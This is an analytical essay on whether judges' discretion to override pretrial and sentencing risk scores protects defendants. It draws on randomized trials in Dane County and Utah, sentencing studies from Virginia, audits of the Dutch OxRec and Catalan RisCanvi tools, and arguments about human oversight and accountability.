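A judge's power to disregard a risk score protects defendants only if judges use it in the right cases. PBS Wisconsin reported on a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, while the defense wanted a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. Asmus, the official in charge, said "I think it's a close call" and ordered the signature bond to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

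The PSA may have settled that case, or Asmus may already have been leaning toward the signature bond and mentioned the PSA because it supported the same decision. The remark doesn't show which, and many statistics on how judges use risk scores have the same problem.

### Agreement and influence

Researchers often report how many of a judge's decisions match a tool's recommendations. A high figure does not necessarily mean the judge is deferring to the tool, because judges and risk tools use many of the same facts and will often agree even if the judge never sees the score. Suppose one judge would match the tool in 70 cases out of 100 without the score, and still matches it in 70 with the score. A second judge would match it in 40 cases without the score and matches it in 70 with it. Both judges agree with the tool 70 percent of the time, but the score has had no visible effect on the first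 judge and has changed at least 30 of the second judge's decisions.

Simple rules can reproduce many of the bail decisions that magistrates make in Harris County, Texas. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 cases decided by 21 magistrates there. For each magistrate, they looked for a short chain of yes-or-no questions, on matters such as age and pending cases, that would reproduce the decisions. They set aside the cases that no good chain could explain, which were between 2 and 33 percent of the total, depending on the magistrate. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a chain of at most five questions reproduced at least 85 percent of the decisions in the remaining cases.

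Predicting the magistrates' decisions accurately is less impressive than it sounds, because they refused a personal bond (release without payment) in 82.5 percent of all cases, so a formula that always predicted refusal would also have done well. A risk tool based on age and criminal record would match many of these decisions whether or not the magistrate looked at it.

Comparing a court before and after it adopts a tool does not isolate the scores' effect on judges either, because courts often change other things at the same time. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA and changing related policies, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. This result does not show how much the judges responded to the scores. Kentucky is also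 a poor guide to merely advisory scores, because a rule there tied a default outcome to the score.

A randomized trial avoids both problems. It randomly selects which cases come with a score, so the cases with and without one should be alike in every other respect. Judges' decisions in the cases without a score then show how often they would have agreed with the tool anyway.

### The Dane County trial

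*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first controlled trial of a risk score in real criminal cases. It ran in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores for all of them. The judge received a printout only if the case number was even. The printout gave the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail.

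The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

The published analyses cover 1,891 people, each at their first arrest during the period. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of cases for each combination of recommendation and decision, and the percentages below come from those counts.

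| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds ordered | 705 | 705 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

In the trial's own figures, judges who had not seen the PSA made decisions that matched its recommendations 70 percent of the time. Seeing it raised that rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead give 70 percent as the rate for judges who received the PSA.

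The PSA therefore changed at least 5.6 percent of decisions, or about one in 18. The share could be higher because 5.6 percent is a net figure. If the PSA led some judges to do the opposite of what it recommended, it must have brought more than 5.6 percent of decisions into agreement with its recommendations.

Judges ordered exactly 705 signature bonds in each group, but the PSA still affected their decisions. It moved some people from signature bonds to cash bail and about as many the other way. The number who had to find money therefore stayed the same, but they were partly different people.

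This bears on the claim, central to *Loomis*, that a judge would have reached the same decision without the score. If the Dane County judges had made that claim after every hearing in which they saw the PSA, most of their claims would have been true, but at least one in 18 would have been false. Neither the judges nor the researchers could have identified the false ones.

### Did the decisions get better?

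To find out whether the PSA improved decisions, the researchers had to count two kinds of error. A judge can order a signature bond for someone who then misses court or gets arrested again, or order cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can identify the second kind in any single case, because that would require knowing what a person who got cash bail would have done without it.

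Randomization still makes it possible to compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, 750 of whom would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Judges without the score order signature bonds for 600 of those 750, so 150 get cash bail needlessly. Judges with the score order signature bonds for 620, so 130 get cash bail needlessly, and the score has prevented 20 needless orders. In reality nobody knows how many defendants would cause no trouble. But if the number were 800 instead of 750, the needless orders would be 200 and 180, and the difference would still be 20. The researchers therefore need only count the people in each group who got signature bonds and caused no trouble.

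Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. They found no significant change in the overall error rate or in either kind of error, whether for all defendants together or separately by sex and race.

A small benefit could still have gone undetected. If the score changes six decisions in every 100, four for the better and two for the worse, the error rate falls by only two points. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, chance can move an error rate of around 30 percent by up to about four points. The trial is therefore evidence against a large improvement or deterioration, but not against a modest one. The analyses also use interim data from about 40 percent of the trial's cases.

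In a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020. Imai's team did not publish its first analysis until almost a year after the memo.

In the Dane County trial, judges' power to disregard the PSA's recommendation protected some defendants. When the judges disagreed with a recommendation, they were usually more lenient. Without seeing the PSA, they ordered signature bonds in 195 cases where it recommended cash bail, and cash bail in only 89 where it recommended a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the PSA automatically would have led to more needless cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge.

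It is less clear that the judges knew when to disregard the score. Ben-Michael's team looked separately at cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail and cases in which it recommended a signature bond. Seeing the recommendation did not make judges significantly better at departing from it in the right cases. The team also tried to work out when a court should show judges the PSA. For new crimes, the best rule they found was to show it only when both numbered scores were fairly high and the flag for violence was present. Even that rule would have reduced errors by only about one case in 100.

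### Men and women in Dane County

The PSA does not use sex to calculate its scores, but it may have affected men and women differently. Among women, 79 percent got signature bonds when the judge did not see the PSA and 84 percent when the judge did. Among men, the share was 74 percent without the PSA and 72 percent with it.

Imai and colleagues also estimated how the judges treated men and women who posed the same risk. Judges without the PSA already seemed more likely to impose cash bail on the men, and the PSA appeared to widen that gap. It seemed to make judges more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward men who were likely to commit a violent crime. The researchers call this evidence "potentially suggestive", and found no similar effect for race.

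The estimate should be treated with caution because the data included only 400 women, few of whom committed a new violent crime. It also depends on assuming that the researchers had all the information that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behavior, but they did not know what the lawyers had said about jobs and families. The later analysis by Ben-Michael's team, which does not need that assumption, found no significant change in errors for either sex.

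If the effect is real, it may be because women tend to have shorter records and therefore lower scores, and a low score makes it easier for a judge to justify leniency. Whatever the cause, a score may still affect men's and women's bail decisions differently even if its formula leaves out sex.

### The Utah trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 first arrests from a larger trial in four Utah counties and finds a clearer effect on decisions. Judges made the initial decision from a file, without a hearing. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, for a randomly selected half of defendants, the PSA. No lawyer was there to point out mistakes in the PSA.

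The judges released 18.3 percent of defendants without requiring cash bail when they did not have the PSA, and 23.6 percent when they did. In a trial of this size, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published shares also imply that decisions matched the recommendation about 42 percent of the time without the PSA and 48 percent with it. This gain of about six points is close to the one in Dane County, although the Utah judges agreed with the recommendation much less often to begin with.

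The PSA was harsher than the judges in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah. In 52.7 percent of the Utah cases without the printout, the judge required cash bail or ordered detention although the PSA would have recommended release. With the printout, the share fell to 46.1 percent. So the Utah judges became more lenient but still rejected most recommendations to release. Because each place has its own judges and rules for turning scores into recommendations, a finding that the tool is harsh or lenient in one county is weak evidence about another.

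Whether the PSA led to better decisions in Utah depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does, which is a value judgment that the trial's data can't settle. Imai and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the PSA under many assumptions about how harmful cash bail and crime are. The worse they assumed cash bail to be, the more often the decisions made with the PSA were better.

The score led to people being released even though the judges could have ignored it. This matters most for the final-say argument because the score's mistakes could affect defendants in the same way.

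### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges have more to weigh at sentencing than at a bail hearing, so a risk score might matter less. The best-known study is by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), whose findings Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize. In 2003 Virginia introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from incarceration. It was separate from the sex-offender assessment in *Brooks*, and judges could reject its recommendation.

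The tool influenced sentences, but judges often departed from it, and its influence faded over time. If judges had gradually come to rely on the tool instead of their own judgment, we would expect its influence to have grown. Because the effect can fade, a court that measures it in the first year may overestimate what it will be in the fifth.

Judges were systematically more lenient than the tool recommended toward some groups, including young defendants, which fits their habit of treating youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who discounts a 19-year-old's score is probably making a worse forecast, because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but may be right that a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence.

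The racial pattern is harder to defend. Black defendants tended to get longer sentences relative to the tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that judges' bias against people outside their own group may explain this, though the study can't rule out that judges were responding to case facts the researchers didn't have. People who worry about racial bias in risk scores often look to judges to correct it, but in Virginia the judges' departures from the tool's advice seem to have added a disparity.

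Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that the people judges incarcerated would have behaved like released people with the same score. If judges were good at spotting the more dangerous people at each score, the real increase in reoffending would have been larger than the simulated one.

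### Which judges override well?

Departing from a score improves a decision only if the judge knows something useful that the formula leaves out. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) tested whether bail judges have such knowledge. Because the courts assigned cases to judges at random, each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If two judges are equally lenient but the people one of them releases get into less trouble, that judge is probably better at choosing whom to release.

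According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study found that some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others did worse. The researchers then collected details from case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant lived out of state. These details helped predict the decisions of the judges who beat the algorithm, which suggests that those judges used the extra information systematically.

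The two groups also paid attention to different things. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not especially predictive of misconduct. Both groups had reasons from outside the formula, and a higher court might have accepted either group's, so the *Loomis* rule that a judge must give independent reasons would not have helped to tell the better judges from the worse.

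A study of New York bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), also in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, raises a similar doubt about the current charge, perhaps the most natural independent reason. These judges could lawfully consider only risk, so they were mistaken to give the charge as much weight as they did. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people with serious charges as if they were dangerous. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those at 48 percent.

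Sometimes a judge knows something important that the data omit. Manchanda and colleagues read the records for a sample of the Harris County decisions that no simple formula could explain. Every one involved an error in the data, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the dataset lacked. Judges need discretion for such cases, but such cases are a minority, and discretion in every case makes decisions less consistent. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate decided them the same way 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

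### Laboratory studies and pooled results

In the laboratory, researchers can measure influence directly by asking people for a prediction, showing them the advice and letting them change their prediction. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants did so in 7 percent of cases. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) compared people who received a risk score with people who did not. The score made people more accurate, but they still did considerably worse than if they had copied it. The score reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race.

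Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who summarize both studies, note some limits of this kind of research. Most participants are members of the public recruited online, not judges. They read a tidy summary of the relevant facts, whereas a judge also hears speeches and sees how the defendant behaves. Nobody goes to jail if they are wrong, and they have no reason to fear a headline about a crime they could have prevented. A judge with that fear may find it much harder to disregard a high score than a low one.

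Studies that compare courts or agencies with and without tools tend to report bigger effects. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 of them and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. At that ratio, a court that would otherwise lock up 50 of every 100 people would lock up about 39 with a tool. The ratio for reoffending was 0.85, also a reduction. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen's team rated the evidence as weak overall. A place that adopts a risk tool to reduce its jail population will probably do other things to reduce it too, as Mecklenburg County did. I put more weight on the two randomized trials, although they cover only bail decisions in two states.

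### Do judges rubber-stamp the score?

If automation bias were strong, decisions should move sharply toward the recommendation once judges see it, but in both trials agreement rose by only about six points. In Virginia, the tool's influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and that risk tools have had modest effects at most. That seems broadly right for advisory scores. Critics are wrong to say that judges in these courts simply follow the score.

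A judge who rejects a risk score may have already decided out of habit or by following the prosecutor, without carefully weighing everything else. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment, a simple rule that used only two factors best described how about three quarters of the participating judges made bail decisions.

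Low average influence can also hide automation bias in the cases where it matters. A judge who usually ignores the score might still accept bad advice in a close case like Asmus's. In the most direct evidence, Dane County judges who saw the PSA were neither better nor worse at departing from it in the right cases. This is mildly reassuring, but it falls short of the careful filtering that the final-say argument requires.

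Weak influence on judges doesn't help the case for risk scores much either, because it limits the good the scores can do. A county that wants better results may then be tempted to turn the scores into default recommendations. That would make decisions more consistent between judges, but it would also reduce the judicial independence that was supposed to make the scores acceptable.

### Secret scores and scores that use sex

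Both trials tested the PSA, an open tool that does not use sex. A judge who saw a high score could see from the printout whether it came from old missed court dates or a pending charge. A judge with a COMPAS chart has less information about what produced the score. That judge might trust the score less and ignore it more often, or follow it more often because there is nothing specific to disagree with. The trials cannot show which. Researchers could find out by giving all the judges in a trial the same score but only half of them the weights.

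The trials suggest roughly how often a hidden error would change judges' decisions if they responded to a secret tool as they did to the PSA. In Dane County, seeing a recommendation of cash bail raised the share of people who got it by 8.3 points, and seeing a recommendation of a signature bond lowered that share by 3.4 points. So if an error in the formula turned 100 recommendations for signature bonds into recommendations for cash bail, about 12 of those people would get cash bail because of the error. The number might be higher if the people affected were closer cases than average, since judges might follow the recommendation more often in those cases.

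The same arithmetic applies to a tool that uses sex. Suppose a county adds points for being male, and this changes the recommendation for 100 men from a signature bond to cash bail. For about 88 of them, the judge makes the same decision he or she would have made anyway. The other 12 get cash bail when a woman with the same record would not have, and none of them can prove that the added points changed the judge's decision.

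## What a judge's responsibility can and cannot repair

The judge who orders cash bail for those 12 men is responsible for every order, even though nobody can tell which orders the added points caused. Whether that responsibility makes up for the points depends on what the men get from it. The judge might correct errors in the score, give each man reasons he can answer, or be someone he can hold to account. People who cite the judge's discretion to defend risk scores seldom say which of these they mean.

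In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) find the same vagueness among officials who require a human in automated decisions. The paper lists nine roles such a person might have. Some are expected, such as fixing mistakes and explaining the result. Less obvious ones include slowing the process down, protecting someone's employment, and merely showing that the authorities have done something about the machine. The person needs to understand the score to correct it, but not to slow the process down.

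### Correcting the score

To correct a risk score, a judge has to know how it works and something about the defendant that the tool leaves out. The judge also needs time to consider both, authority to depart from the score, and no reason to fear doing so. The law gives that authority to every judge who receives an advisory score, but the other conditions depend on the court.

What a judge needs to know depends on the kind of error. If a clerk has made a mistake in the file, secrecy keeps the judge from seeing how many points the mistake added. Secrecy does less harm when the defendant's circumstances are unusual. A magistrate can see why an immigration hold matters, for example, without knowing the score's weights. Manchanda and colleagues found that magistrates in Harris County seemed willing to release people already under such holds without payment, because they expected immigration authorities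 to deal with them.

Knowing more than the tool does not always help a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo, which no database records, but that the defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness can also influence the decision. Judges probably can't easily tell a useful hunch from a useless one by how it feels.

Bias in the score is the hardest thing for a judge to correct because it isn't visible in any one case file. Spanish prisons use a tool called TVR when deciding on temporary releases. According to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025), its designers used a sample of nearly 1,500 prisoners, of whom only 62 were women, and the prison service has changed it only once, in the early 1990s. Even an official who knows a female prisoner well can't tell from her score how little of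 the data behind it came from women.

A judge who knows that a tool ignores sex and overstates women's risk can make the estimate more accurate by lowering a woman's score. But this classifies her by sex, just as a formula with separate weights for men and women would. Anyone who thinks the Constitution bars the state from using sex in the formula should also object to the judge using it afterward, even though the judge can't correct the error any other way.

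Human review can improve a bad system without fixing it. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan program that flagged people for benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, so the gap only roughly measures what the reviewers contributed.

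### Do the people who use a tool notice that it is broken?

Dutch probation staff must use a tool called OxRec whenever they advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. It uses 13 facts, including age, sex and drug use, to estimate a person's chance of reoffending within two years. Staff may adopt the estimate or give reasons for departing from it. The formula is public and fairly simple. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (roughly, "high-risk use of algorithms"), a 2026 report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, found that the tool had been giving incorrect estimates since the probation service adopted it in 2018.

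The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in predicting general reoffending, instead of the 0.571 the tool's developers had published. The inspectorate estimated from simulations that about 21 percent of cases would have fallen into a different risk category, usually a higher one, if the probation service had used the tool as intended. For general reoffending, the estimates were too low in three quarters of the simulated cases, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where they were too high, the average error was 6.2 points, and some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points.

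These faults went unnoticed for years because an adviser who reads 34 percent when the correct figure is 39 has nothing to compare it with. Whether or not the person reoffends, the outcome is compatible with both figures. Careful interviews with offenders would not have revealed the mistake either. Someone had to compare the program with the published formula, which one programmer could have done in 2018.

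The probation service had not prepared its staff to question the tool either. The inspectorate found that staff did not know enough about how OxRec worked to recognize when its estimate was less reliable. The service encouraged them to adopt the estimate in some situations, and told them in an internal podcast that their judgment without it was no better than tossing a coin.

The inspectorate did not investigate how far the scores changed the advice, or how much weight prosecutors and courts gave that advice. Some advisers may have corrected bad estimates without knowing that the software was at fault. That is a weak safeguard because it depends on luck, and it did not lead anyone to repair the tool. When the inspectorate said it would be logical to suspend OxRec if it could not be repaired quickly, the probation service replied that suspension would seriously disrupt its work, even though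 each adviser was free to set a score aside.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Staff interview prisoners every six months and record 43 risk factors, more than 100 reviewers check the data, and the tool gives a red, yellow or green rating (Euronews, 2024). An audit called the calculations "opaque" and found that front-line staff were confused about how the tool arrived at a rating. Professionals make the final decision and may disagree with the tool. But their assessment seems to match the tool's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

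Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi* interprets the agreement as acceptance by default. That may be right, but agreement alone can't establish it. The confusion the auditors found is better evidence, because people who don't know how a rating is produced can't check it, even if they can disagree with it.

More frequent disagreement with the scores would not be reassuring in itself. American federal probation officers may override the risk category that the PCRA assigns. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that these overrides moved people among the risk categories without improving the predictions.

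### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks findings like these undermine policies that rely on humans to oversee government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 require the human's involvement to be "meaningful". The rulings in *Loomis* and *Malenchik* are among those that stress discretion.

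Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that these policies require of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt bad tools and then blame the people who use them.

For the first claim, Green examines what meaningful oversight is supposed to require: freedom to disagree with the tool, an understanding of how it works, and independent attention to everything else that matters. Judges are already free to disagree. Understanding is harder to supply, because in several experiments explanations led people to trust a model's advice more even when it was wrong, and in another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at catching its mistakes. Independent attention is also hard to secure, because training does not eliminate automation bias. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, a risk score also made judges, law students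 and members of the public give risk more weight relative to other considerations, and Green thinks people do not notice this happening.

That last effect is easy to miss in statistics about how often judges agree with a score. A judge might reject the score's estimate and still focus mainly on risk, when the defendant's youth or the minor nature of the crime deserved more attention.

Disclosing a formula may help defendants a good deal even if it does little for judges. The experiments that seem to weigh against disclosure tested people who were trying to use a model's advice. A defense lawyer with a points table is trying to discredit the score by finding a mistake that helps a particular client.

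Green overstates the first claim when he applies it to judges. He writes that American judges who depart from a score usually do so in harmful ways, often by detaining people the tool would release. But in the Dane County trial, judges who disagreed with the PSA were usually more lenient than it was. Still, hardly anyone has shown that judges reliably pick out the bad scores, which is enough to cast doubt on the final-say argument.

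Green proposes moving the main check from the individual decision to the institution. An agency would have to justify its choice of tool in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved that justification and evidence. Green argues that a judge's oversight gives a court little reason to accept COMPAS if the court would otherwise reject it.

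The OxRec affair supports Green, because the faults were in the software and an institution could have found them before the first case. But a check made that early can't catch a clerk who later confuses two men with similar names. Someone has to catch that at the hearing, so Green's proposal is better as an addition to the judge's review than as a substitute for it.

### Reasons the defendant can answer

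Even a judge who never catches an error might make a decision fairer by explaining it. Crootof and colleagues note that people subject to a legal system should be able to tell their own story, which they can do properly only if they know the story others are telling about them. The judge therefore has to know the real grounds for the decision, state them, and have time to listen to the reply.

If the formula is secret, the judge can tell the defendant that a tool rated him high risk, but not which facts led to that rating. The judge might guess that it reflects his missed court dates, and the defendant could waste his few minutes answering that guess. Or the judge might leave out the score and cite only the defendant's record. The defendant can answer those reasons, but they may not be the ones that decided his case.

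Gender presents the opposite problem from secrecy. If a published table adds 3 points for being male, the judge can state the reason exactly, and it is true, but the defendant has no answer to it. He can deny that he missed a hearing, or explain that he was in the hospital, but he can't deny being a man, and saying that he is unlike most men only asks the court to ignore the statistic. His objection is to the rule that counts gender, and a judge does not answer it by reading the rest of his file carefully.

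Some people hold that a human decision-maker shows respect for the defendant simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues call this the strong version of the dignity argument and find a weaker version more palatable, in which the human matters because they consider the person's circumstances or let the person contest the decision. Under the strong version, even a magistrate who glanced at a number and signed the form would show respect. Under the weaker version, respect depends on what happens at the hearing, so a defendant who can't find out what he is contesting gets less of it.

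### Someone to hold to account

A defendant may also want someone to answer for the decision. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision can fairly bear responsibility for what a human and a machine produce together. Judges have the power and, one hopes, the judgment, but they often lack the information and time.

When the conditions are missing, the result can be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and found that responsibility could fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. She compares the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and bought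 it.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of the U.S. Navy ship McCain, which crashed after its crew lost track of which station was steering. The captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed some safeguards, and the notice showing who had control was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

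A judge has much more power than most of Elish's operators. Nobody orders a judge in Wisconsin to give weight to COMPAS, and a judge who sends someone to prison based on a chart he or she does not understand deserves blame. Elish's idea fits better when no judge could have found the defect, such as swapped formulas in the software or a badly chosen norming group. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that failures of automated systems in general are often outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

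Everyone involved can also avoid responsibility by shifting the blame. A judge can point to the score, the company to its advice that users apply their own judgment, and the agency to both. Green describes this happening after Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the police for misusing the match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective deserved some of the blame, but the chief and the companies had made the decisions that gave detectives such a system to use.

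A defendant's bad risk score depends on the choice of tool, norming group and cut-offs. The judge did not make those choices, so holding the judge to account for the sentence does not address them.

### The mistake that makes the news

Accountability changes how judges behave, sometimes for the worse. When a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, people can identify both the victim and the judge responsible. But nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, because that person had no chance to prove it.

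Suppose a judge expects ten times as much criticism for releasing someone who commits a crime as for detaining someone who would not have. The judge would then attract the least criticism by detaining everyone whose risk is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, even though ten of every 11 people at that threshold would not commit a crime if released.

Studies of past releases have the same limitation. Eticas Foundation cites a study of 410 Catalan prisoners who received temporary release in 2010. Among those with a high or medium RisCanvi rating, 42.7 percent did not reoffend. But the study could not include prisoners who were kept in prison because of their rating, and those are the people an overcautious official would have wronged.

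A score makes the blame a judge risks more uneven. If a judge releases a person with a high score and the release goes wrong, the judge seems to have ignored a warning, while detaining a person with a low score rarely draws criticism. A low score can also help the defendant by giving a nervous judge a way to defend the release if it goes wrong, which may partly explain why the Utah judges released more people when they had the PSA. There is little direct evidence on judges' motives. The overrides toward detention that Green reports could reflect fear of blame or a sincere belief that the tool was too lenient.

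Secrecy makes it harder for a judge to depart from a high score, because the judge can only say that he or she disagreed with it. If the judge knows how the score was produced and can say on the record that it comes mainly from, for example, two very old missed hearings, he or she has a decent defense if the decision turns out badly.

### Judges have always used flawed evidence

Defenders of the final-say argument have a good reply to much of this, which is that judges have never had perfect information. They hear witnesses with poor memories, informants who want a deal, and relatives who promise that the defendant has changed. Nobody suggests excluding every source that is sometimes mistaken. Courts trust judges to give each source the weight it deserves, and an appeals court can review a judge's reasons if the judge goes wrong.

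Unaided judges are not a high standard for risk scores to meet, either. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences on average in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. The Harris County magistrates agreed with one another on similar cases only slightly more often than chance. In *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, a profile from the Catalan research institution ICREA, the computer scientist reports that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts, helps officials decide consistently, and tends to be more lenient than they are. A prisoner might reasonably prefer it to an official's unaided judgment.

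Courts can also make the judge's check more effective. Despite his doubts, Green reports evidence that people can use an algorithm's advice better if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing it. A court could adopt that practice immediately, and it would add a few minutes to each case.

This defense answers the demand that a tool be flawless, but it works less well for a secret tool. Courts tolerate unreliable witnesses partly because the other side can question them. A defendant can ask an informant what the prosecutor promised him, but he can't question how a tool weighs a factor if that weight is undisclosed. An appeal helps only if the judge's stated reasons include the error, and it may take longer than the detention it concerns.

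A judge's responsibility for the decision hardly answers the objection to using gender. A shaky witness is a problem because the testimony may be false, but a man who objects to extra points for his sex can accept that the statistic behind them is true.

If risk scores belong in court because judges are biased and inconsistent without them, then the justification rests on how well the scores perform, and their defenders need evidence that decisions improve when judges have them. Defenders also can't rely on those same judges to catch the scores' flaws unless they show that judges are better at checking predictions than at making them.

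### Seeming fair and being fair

Courts also care whether the public accepts their decisions, and having a human judge seems to help. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. Green cites other research in which people considered decisions by algorithms less fair and trustworthy than those by humans, and found being evaluated by one dehumanizing.

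These studies measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people accept a decision, not whether they have good reason to. Perceived legitimacy matters because courts depend on people turning up and obeying orders. But hearing that "a judge makes the final decision" could reassure people equally whether the judge checks every entry or signs whatever arrives. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human may make a decision appear more legitimate even when the human's explanation is inaccurate. If so, the final-say argument could persuade the public even in courts where judges do not really make the decision.

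Distrust of algorithms is also a poor guide. It might lead people to prefer a magistrate whose decisions nobody has ever checked over an open, well-tested score that kept more defendants out of jail.

Martin and Waldman also found that the source of the data influenced their participants far more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. The data had either been gathered for that particular decision or come from a third party that had pooled it. A judge's approval doesn't change where the data came from. If people feel the same way about criminal courts, a county that wants them to trust its scores might do better to explain whose records went into the formula than to repeat that a judge has the last word.

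## When the score becomes a default, a bar to a hearing or the decision

A judge's freedom to ignore a risk score protects a defendant less when a rule ties a result to the score. In Kentucky, a judge must give a reason to depart from the result tied to a low or moderate score. In Louisiana, a moderate or high score bars prisoners from asking for parole, and the people who decide parole cases can't make an exception.

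### Kentucky's default

Under House Bill 463, which Kentucky enacted in 2011, judges must consider a risk score when they set bail. If the score is low or moderate, the judge must either release the defendant without requiring money up front or give a reason for not doing so.

Kentucky judges usually found a reason to depart from the default. Megan Stevenson analyzed more than a million of the state's criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had always followed the default, about 90 percent of defendants would have qualified for immediate release without payment. Judges granted it to about 29 percent at the first bail decision.

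The law did at first lead judges to rely much less on money bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, perhaps because many of those spared money bail would have paid it. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose. The drop in money bail and the rise in releases then faded as judges returned to their old habits. A duty to give reasons evidently doesn't constrain judges much if a few words will satisfy it.

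In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright studied what the recommendation added to the score, using the fact that the Kentucky law attached a lenient recommendation to some scores but not to others. In borderline cases, the recommendation made lenient bail decisions about 40 percent more common. If judges would otherwise have been lenient to 30 of 100 such defendants, the recommendation would raise that number to about 42.

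This contradicts the claim that the score is only information. A judge who reads "moderate risk" learns the same thing about the defendant with or without a recommendation, so something other than information must have changed the decisions.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation helped protect judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the law recommended release. The judge in the earlier example expects ten times as much criticism for a bad release as for a needless detention, and so detains everyone whose risk is above about 9 percent. If the recommendation halves the criticism for a bad release, that threshold rises to about 17 percent. The judge then releases people with risks between 9 and 17 percent despite learning nothing new about them.

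A default of release can make it easier for a timid judge to be lenient, but a default of detention would make it harder, because releasing someone would then mean rejecting official advice as well as taking a risk.
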